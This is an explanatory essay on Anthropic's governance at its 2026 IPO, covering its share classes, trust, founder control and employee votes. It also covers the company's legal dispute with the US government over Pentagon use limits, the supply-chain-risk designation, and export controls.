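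Without that share, the founders would have become a minority. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put the stake of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at only about 2%. The amended prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares for each founder, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price. That is 9% to 13% of the company, depending on how many options held by others are included.

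Anthropic's filing justifies the extra votes by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In the filing, the company also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

### What each class of share can do

Anthropic has five classes of shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes most of their rights, and Zvi Mowshowitz explains others on his blog, thezvi, in a close reading of the prospectus.

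| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
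| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of protected matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company acknowledges that this structure has no direct precedent among public companies and could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder.

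Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest partners from voting. Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so they would otherwise be two of the biggest voters. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own AI laboratory. If a partner sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, they usually convert to Class A shares, which carry a vote. The rule therefore limits the influence of Google and Amazon without making their shares much harder to sell.

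### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. It intends the trust to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Short terms usually make office-holders easier to replace, but here the trustees themselves make that decision.

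The early trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson. Both had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Christiano has since left. In mid-2026 there were three trustees, according to the anonymous site Parallax:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
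- Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a former justice of California's Supreme Court

Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined the trust in July (Stan 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). Cuéllar apparently left later in the year, which would again leave three trustees in a body designed for five.

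The trust gained its seats on the board slowly. In December 2023 it could elect only one of five directors, and Anthropic planned to phase in the rest. It first chose Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, then Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Parallax dates the trust's majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became its fourth director on a board of seven.

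The majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left the trust's three directors and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie, so for months Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. No one had taken any power from the trustees, but they had not filled the seat.

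The slow start has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic always meant to transfer control in stages and good directors are hard to find. This explains the years before April 2026 better than the months after May, when the trust already had full authority and the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history.

### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, including the chief executive and the president, and would not gain that power once it had its full share of board seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus also rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees do not decide when to release a model or what Claude may refuse to do. Under the charter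 in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trustees can remove and replace the directors they elect. If Anthropic's chief executive insisted on releasing a model that the trustees considered dangerous, they could ask their four directors to intervene. The directors would have to use their own judgment, because they owe their duties to the company and its stated purpose, not to the trust. If two of them refused to act, the trustees could replace both. Determined trustees could thus get the chief executive dismissed within a few meetings, if no private agreement limits their choice of directors.

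OpenAI's Foundation can act more directly, because its safety committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's trustees can change a decision only by replacing the people in charge or threatening to. That makes them less likely to interfere in ordinary business, as the company intended, but it also means that any intervention causes a crisis.

### Counting the votes

A majority of the founders directs all of their 50.1% of the vote, so any four of the seven can decide how it is cast, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the board proposed a merger that four founders supported and three opposed, Founder LLC would cast its entire 50.1% in favour, and the merger would pass even if every other shareholder voted against it. Those four founders would together own between 5% and 7% of the company.

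The founders could also deadlock if one of them left and the other six split evenly. The Class F share would then vote in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' bloc would count in favour too, and it would pass. Class A shareholders, including the founders through their personal Class A shares, would therefore decide the matter. Anthropic warns that without a deadlock, Class A investors cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

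If the trustees of Anthropic's trust decide by simple majority, three of five could choose four of the company's seven directors, and with three trustees in office, two could. Four directors were enough to remove Altman at OpenAI in 2023. Two trustees could start a similar removal at Anthropic by choosing new directors, but four directors would have to vote for it. Even then, the founders could elect the dismissed chief executive to one of the three board seats they control.

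Public shareholders still have a few rights. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter change that would worsen its rights. Shareholders may also sue over the public benefit duties. The listing has made this easier because the threshold for listed companies now applies, which is holdings of $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Such a suit would still be hard to win.

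Unlike Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg alone has most of the votes, Anthropic spreads control among seven founders and adds a separate trust that chooses most of the board. The founders can disagree, and the trust does not depend on their votes, which is an improvement on rule by one person. But the founders have worked together for many years, two of them are siblings, and the chief executive belongs to the group that elects the directors the trust does not choose, so outsiders cannot assume that the seven vote independently.

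### Who can overrule the trust

Fried and Reiter criticise guardians that nobody can remove. They prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because, by their account, a supermajority of investors can terminate Anthropic's trust, as Fortune reports.

The exact terms of the override have been hard to establish. Reports before the filing put the threshold at 85% of the votes. The machine-checked database Longterm Wiki records an earlier threshold of 75%, which applied until November 2025 and excluded some kinds of share. It also notes an alternative route through majorities of the founders and of certain investors. In October 2026, loops found no override in the charter, which required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

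If an 85% rule applied to general votes, all the other shareholders together would have only 49.9%, so Amazon, a pension fund or a hostile bidder could not end the trust against the founders' wishes, however many Class A shares it bought. The founders could not end it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, which is about 70% of everyone else's votes.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders an easier route, because they can overrule the trust with the support of employees, who work for them. Class E shares appear to exist for this sort of decision, since they carry votes only on a few protected matters.

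Suppose the trust's directors dismiss Dario Amodei over the release of a new model, and at least four founders want him back. Founder LLC casts its vote against the trust, and the founders ask staff to do the same. If the staff agree, the founders can end the trust's control and restore him. Otherwise, the override fails and the dismissal stands. This formal vote is a better way to settle such a dispute than a mass resignation. OpenAI's staff could reach a similar result only by signing a letter and threatening to leave.

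The usual worry about an investor override is that trustees will give in to people who want profits. Anthropic's trustees have more reason to fear the founders, who run the company and whose conduct the trust is supposed to check. This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors but weakens it against management.

### How far the employees govern themselves

Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose two researchers do the same work and each pledges half of their shares. One joined early and owns shares worth $40 million, while the other joined last year and owns shares worth $400,000. The first has about a hundred times as many votes. An employee who pledges nothing has almost no votes.

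The rule sensibly aims to reduce conflicts of interest. The value of their shares probably influenced some of the people who signed the letter at OpenAI, but someone who has promised shares to charity no longer expects to keep the money and so has less reason to protect the shares' value. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times. Pledging doesn't remove the conflict, though, because most employees who pledge some of their shares will keep others, and they may want the charities they support to receive as much as possible.

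The rule also concentrates the vote. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 300 early employees had made 90% of the pledges, they would have about 90% of the Class E votes and could outvote the other 5,000. Early employees are also more likely than recent hires to know the founders well and share their outlook. A vote that depends on charitable giving may favour the moral outlook of effective altruism, because the company has long had links with that movement and its supporters often pledge large sums.

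This is a limited form of self-governance. All kinds of employees can vote, so a sales manager with a large pledge has more say than a safety researcher with a small one. Employees do not vote on the choice of chief executive, the research programme or the release of a model. Staff have no seats on the trust or in Founder LLC, although several of the founders are scientists. In this respect Anthropic resembles the professor-run German university before 1971.

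In the Hannover case, the German constitutional court ruled that the more power managers have over researchers, the more say the researchers must have. Applied to Anthropic, that rule would require giving researchers more say than they have now. The founders and directors decide everything that matters to the researchers, whose only formal part in choosing them comes through a vote on whether to overrule the trust. That vote could still matter a great deal in a crisis. If the founders wanted to dissolve the trust because it had taken a safety warning seriously, employees could withhold their votes.

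It is less useful in the opposite case, where safety researchers believe the founders are about to release a dangerous model and the trustees do nothing. None of the known powers of Class E lets the researchers dismiss a trustee or call in a new board. They can argue, sue as shareholders or leave.

Anthropic's staff may find it easier to leave once its shares trade publicly. The Tech Portal reports that staff could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Once those restrictions end, researchers can sell their shares before they quit, which OpenAI's staff could not easily do in November 2023. They would be freer to resign on principle but would have less reason to stay and contest decisions they oppose.

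### Money as a source of control

Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its expected proceeds from the share sale at about $79.4 billion, and a private sale of shares to six technology companies raised another $26 billion.

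Altogether that is about $237 billion, more than three times the next year's commitments but only about a quarter of all its commitments. The directors could therefore afford to delay a new model for several months, but whoever had elected them, they could not stop selling advanced AI for several years unless suppliers released the company from its contracts or investors kept funding it. The Wall Street Journal's figures, which Mowshowitz quotes, include $111 billion of planned spending with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, regardless of how much computing power Anthropic uses. Neither Google nor Amazon has a vote, but both are large shareholders and essential suppliers.

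On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe. The founders' votes make the promise more credible, since no shareholder can dismiss him for keeping it. But Mowshowitz criticises the prospectus for playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as committing Anthropic to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The share structure leaves the founders free to sacrifice profit, and the trust's directors would have to act if the founders did not do so.

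### Are the trustees the right people?

Critics argue that the trustees know too little about the problem the trust exists to address. Christiano had spent years on AI safety, but the trustees who served in 2026 came mainly from global health, foreign policy, law and economics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The board has a similar gap. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, a former White House official. At OpenAI, a computer scientist chairs the equivalent committee.

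The choice of trustees is defensible because their main task is to choose directors and judge their performance, and experience of running large institutions helps with both. Bernanke led a central bank that elected politicians often wanted to influence, which is good preparation for defending an independent body. Narasimhan runs a company whose products must pass safety trials before it can sell them. Trustees can also hire experts, and a group of only AI researchers might be too close to the company's own staff.

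These arguments do not justify having no trustee with deep knowledge of AI safety. Anthropic lists that subject first among the areas of expertise the trustees should cover. When a safety team and the chief executive disagree about a test result, trustees without that background must rely on one side's explanation. OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2023. The trust was designed for five trustees and has three, so it could add two people able to evaluate such a dispute.

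### The unpublished agreements

For years, outsiders had to work out the trust's powers from incomplete information. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew on copies of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware. It criticized an unfilled board seat and described the trust as unproven. In October 2026, outsiders still could not read the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement, to which the trust seems to be a party. The voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in a particular way. If so, the count of four directors out of seven would overstate the trustees' freedom.

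Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. The trustees at the imaginary company Northlight lost their independence by accepting the chief executive's candidates, and nothing in the company's rules showed it. Anthropic's president, who is also a founder, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power therefore makes it easier for a founder to influence the choice of directors. The trust still makes the final choice for its own seats, and a president may know which candidates understand the business. Even so, publishing the agreements would let outsiders check whether the trustees search for candidates themselves.

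A stock market listing helps because American securities rules require companies to file their charter, bylaws and important contracts. loops expected the trust agreement and the voting agreement to appear in those filings, but argued that Anthropic should have published them sooner. People affected by Claude had the same interest in those documents before they could buy shares.

### The case for and against founder control

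Just before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing a protest called the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself and to consolidate power, and notes that Anthropic itself warns of these dangers. On this view, no arrangement of shares can make it safe for seven people to direct such a project.

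Anthropic's defenders can reply that someone must hold the votes, and that a company that expects to build dangerous technology has good reason to keep control away from the highest bidder. If the founders had held only ordinary shares, other shareholders would have had most of the votes, and few investors buy shares hoping the company will give up revenue. The founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. They have also pledged most of their wealth to charity and accepted a trust that can choose a majority of the board against their wishes.

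This is a strong argument against control by investors but a weaker one for control by these seven people. The case for trusting them rests on their character, which may change and which outsiders cannot test. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often described as a co-founder, is not in Founder LLC, according to Protos, which gives no reason. Legal 500 notes that the Class F share has no time limit. The founders could have limited their extra votes to a fixed number of years and asked shareholders to renew them.

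Whether this amounts to board capture depends on the trust. The founders alone cannot remove the trust's directors, and the trust can replace the chief executive's allies on the board, so each side can correct the other. If the trustees became too close to the founders, or left seats empty as they did in 2026, that check would not work in practice. The public has no vote in either body and could do little about it.

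### When the founders leave

The founders' share lapses once most of the founders have gone. As their number falls, fewer people are needed to direct its votes. With five continuing founders, three would be enough. The Class E shares, which give employees their votes, end at the same time. A researcher who joins Anthropic in 2026 and stays for twenty years might therefore have no special vote for the second half of that career.

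General voting power would then pass to the ordinary shareholders, who would elect the directors the trust does not choose. To slow down a hostile buyer, the board would divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares would need more than one annual meeting to win all the shareholder-elected seats, and would still face a majority chosen by the trust. Most large American companies have moved this century to electing every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders.

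The trust would become the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Founders and employees would lose their means of overruling it when their shares lapse, leaving only whatever power the other shareholders have to dissolve it. Three or five people who choose their own successors would then face the objection that Fried and Reiter raise against OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, that the successors may care about something none of the founders foresaw.

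Anthropic has also planned for the trust's special share to disappear or pass to someone else. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, an arrangement the company says preserves "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without the trust, those provisions would be as weakly enforced as at any public benefit corporation. Shareholders could sue, but nobody with a duty to the mission would choose the directors.

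Both the trust and the founders' share make it very hard for anyone, including a government, to buy control of Anthropic. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure". But a government that is also a customer can apply pressure without owning shares, as the Pentagon had already done that year.

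## Anthropic and the US government: what a state can do from outside

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The relationship broke down seven months later because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government shut the company out of defence work and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

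### Two limits the Pentagon wanted removed

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon used a special version of Claude, supplied through partner companies on looser terms than the commercial version. It could use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Pentagon's systems or see what users there asked Claude to do.

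In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, the Maryland radio station WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore about whether a supplier should have any say over what the Pentagon could lawfully do, rather than about a planned operation. The Pentagon objected to any such say, while Anthropic did not want to rely only on laws it considered out of date.

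Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which would bar it from certain government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

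Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* notes that the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

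Agencies began dropping Claude within hours. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as the government was cutting ties with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and its own safety controls to prevent the uses that Anthropic had tried to exclude. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed those controls as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival that had just won the business. Other suppliers had little room to ask for stricter limits, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

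### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each on 9 March. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, explains how far each law reaches.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
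| Risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Reach | Pentagon contracts for military information systems | Pentagon systems and contract work, and possibly civilian agencies after a further review |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | An appeals panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |
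| Latest position | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition. Congress wrote the 2010 law to catch covert sabotage, such as by a foreign intelligence service, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Officials had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and she saw no reason to think Anthropic would.

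She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation, although the department's rules assign that assessment to its intelligence under secretary. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

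Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she refused the government even a short pause before her order took effect.

The appeals court in Washington was more cautious about interfering with the military. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, it had refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

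In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law without a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". On this reasoning, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed.

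The majority rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy and cut it off only when it refused a contract term. That explains well why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but less well why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. His lawyers conceded in California that no law allowed this.

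Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had written the 2018 law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that insisted on terms it disliked.

Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government asked the court on 18 November to deny the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse expects this one to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's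 Case Next?*).

### When influence over a model counts as the risk

The appeals ruling has consequences for every AI developer because it treated Anthropic's ability to influence its own model as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply updates.

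The supporting evidence was thin. The judges cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. The judges also cited a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to the California court, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

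Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The worry is fair, but it applies to any company's model, because nobody can fully predict what one will do. Every developer also decides in training what its model will refuse. The National Law Review extends the reasoning to an ordinary software provider, which could cut off a government customer for not paying its bills.

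The ruling creates a problem for internal safeguards. A company is better able to hold to its limits if it has a mission guardian that insists on them and founders whom investors cannot remove for keeping them. Under the majority's reading, that ability is a reason for the Pentagon to exclude the company. The ruling does not make Anthropic retrain Claude, and other customers can still buy it. But a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to show that nobody inside it could impose such limits.

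### What the trustees and employees did

Anthropic held to its terms because its chief executive wanted to and nobody with power over him stopped him. The company's unusual structure probably had little to do with its refusal. In February 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not yet elect a majority of the board, and the founders did not yet have their special share. The trustees have no authority over contracts and no role in the California court's account of the negotiations. Amodei and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, represented the company at the February meeting.

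The structure would matter more in a similar dispute today. Investors could not dismiss Amodei for losing government business, because the founders can outvote them. If management gave in, the trustees could replace the directors who had allowed it, though probably only after the company had signed the contract. Employees would have no vote on it. None of these groups could win back a customer or lift a designation.

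The company's size also protected it. The appeals judges noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion after the exclusion. A smaller developer that earned most of its revenue from defence would have had to choose between keeping its limits and staying in business, regardless of who elected its board.

In late February, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic by signing an open letter that asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI, whose staff had no vote on the contract, accepted the Pentagon's clause anyway. Employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to recognise dangerous uses of AI.

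An Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael cited the question as a sign that the company might interfere. The government's lawyers also relied on Amodei's leaked memo to staff, which became public only after Hegseth had signed the designation. If remarks like these can be used as evidence that a company is a security risk, its managers have a reason to discourage employees from questioning military work.

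### Export controls and compulsory production

The government can restrict even a company that has no defence contracts. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos 5 model. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on government control of AI, describes how the administration then imposed export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. These controls were so broad that they took the model off the market altogether.

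Officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the officials gave no evidence or details, and that Amazon, whose cloud service hosts Anthropic's models, had apparently raised the concern. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restriction. Officials let the model return after Anthropic explained how its classifiers detect and block dangerous requests.

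A government has a good reason to stop the sale of a model that could help criminals break into hospitals or power grids. But in June, outsiders could not judge the danger, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a process.

An export control binds the company no matter who chose its directors, so neither a trust nor a founders' share can lift it. The founders' votes do let management wait or go to court without fearing a shareholder revolt. The trustees could replace directors who accepted unrelated conditions, such as a change in research priorities, to get the model back on sale. Employees have no formal part in either decision. The order's effect on the wider industry may last longer. Leicht expects that no sensible developer will now release a leading model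 without consulting the government first.

The Defense Production Act would allow more direct control, because the government could tell a company what to supply as well as what not to sell. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it but chose the designation instead. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that required developers of powerful models to report safety tests and large computing clusters. That order applied to every developer above a threshold, whereas an order to supply Claude without its two limits would single out one company's product.

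If such an order came, replacing the directors would not help, because the new ones would face the same legal duty. The founders' votes would not help either. Anthropic could ask a court to decide whether the act lets the government demand a differently trained model, a question no court has settled. Researchers could resign, since an order to the company would not oblige them to stay. Their departure would make it harder to build the next model, but the government could still demand the current one.

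### Requests that carry no legal force

The government exerts much of its influence by asking companies to cooperate. An executive order from June 2026 rejects compulsory licences for AI models but sets up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access to their most capable systems for up to 30 days before release. Leicht warns that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, will define which models the scheme covers, and that officials who dislike a model could take longer to test it. He also reports that the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to its Mythos model, which it had shared with selected organisations to help them secure their software. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6.

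The New York Times reported that in December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against misuse.

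The agency had a serious reason to ask, because a published method of breaking common encryption could expose bank accounts and medical records. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it may want to keep some weaknesses secret even when the public would be safer if engineers fixed them.

Internal rules could do more against government requests than against legal orders, since a company is free to refuse a request. The founders' votes protect managers whether they refuse or quietly agree, and the trustees may never hear about an agreement. A company could require its managers to report every government request to the trustees within a few days, and to consult elected researchers before stopping a line of research. Anthropic's employees have no right to such consultation. Even Germany's constitutional guarantee of academic freedom gives researchers little protection when their institution's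 leaders give up the work voluntarily.

### The state as shareholder

In August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign, but he softened after the two men met. Two weeks after the demand, the US government converted grants it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10%. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government had its greatest influence over Intel before it owned any shares. The Cairo Review calls the stake an interesting precedent for AI companies, and Trump has shown interest in the government holding shares in those too.

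China uses much smaller holdings with stronger rights. Through special management shares, a state-backed investor buys about 1% of a company or a subsidiary and gets a say in its decisions. In 2021 one such investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize its AI companies, because it can already steer them through registration rules, data laws and access to computing power. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable.

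Share structures protect AI companies best when a state tries to gain influence by buying shares. If the US government bought ordinary Anthropic shares, the founders could outvote it, and it would have no influence over the trust's seats on the board. Creating a new class of shares with special rights for the state would normally require a change to the charter, which the founders could block. Anthropic's employees could vote on the change only if it affected one of their few protected matters. OpenAI's Foundation offers similar protection.

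However, a government that wanted a special share could use its other powers to get the company's consent. If an export control kept a company's main product off the market, the company might accept a state-appointed director in return for a licence, and the founders would then vote to approve the concession. The Cairo Review expects the United States to begin with reporting requirements, move on to conditions on release and then draw AI companies into classified work, with nationalisation only after a crisis. The steps before nationalisation could give the state a large degree of control without owning any shares.

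### The case for elected governments

The best argument against Anthropic is that voters in a democracy choose the people who command the armed forces and can remove them at the next election, but have no such power over Amodei. One can accept this argument without approving of how the Trump administration behaved. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made this argument in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company".

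Many people agree with Anthropic's two limits, but the same principle would protect limits they dislike. The founders of Northlight, the imaginary AI company, might forbid the army to use their model to defend an ally that had recently raised taxes on their business. Voters could not overrule them. The more the armed forces depend on a few companies, the more power such founders would have over foreign policy.

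Military planners also need to know in advance whether their tools will work. Michael told the California court that, in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that account is right, officers might have had to wait for a company's approval during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential systems keeping control over lawful military uses after the sale.

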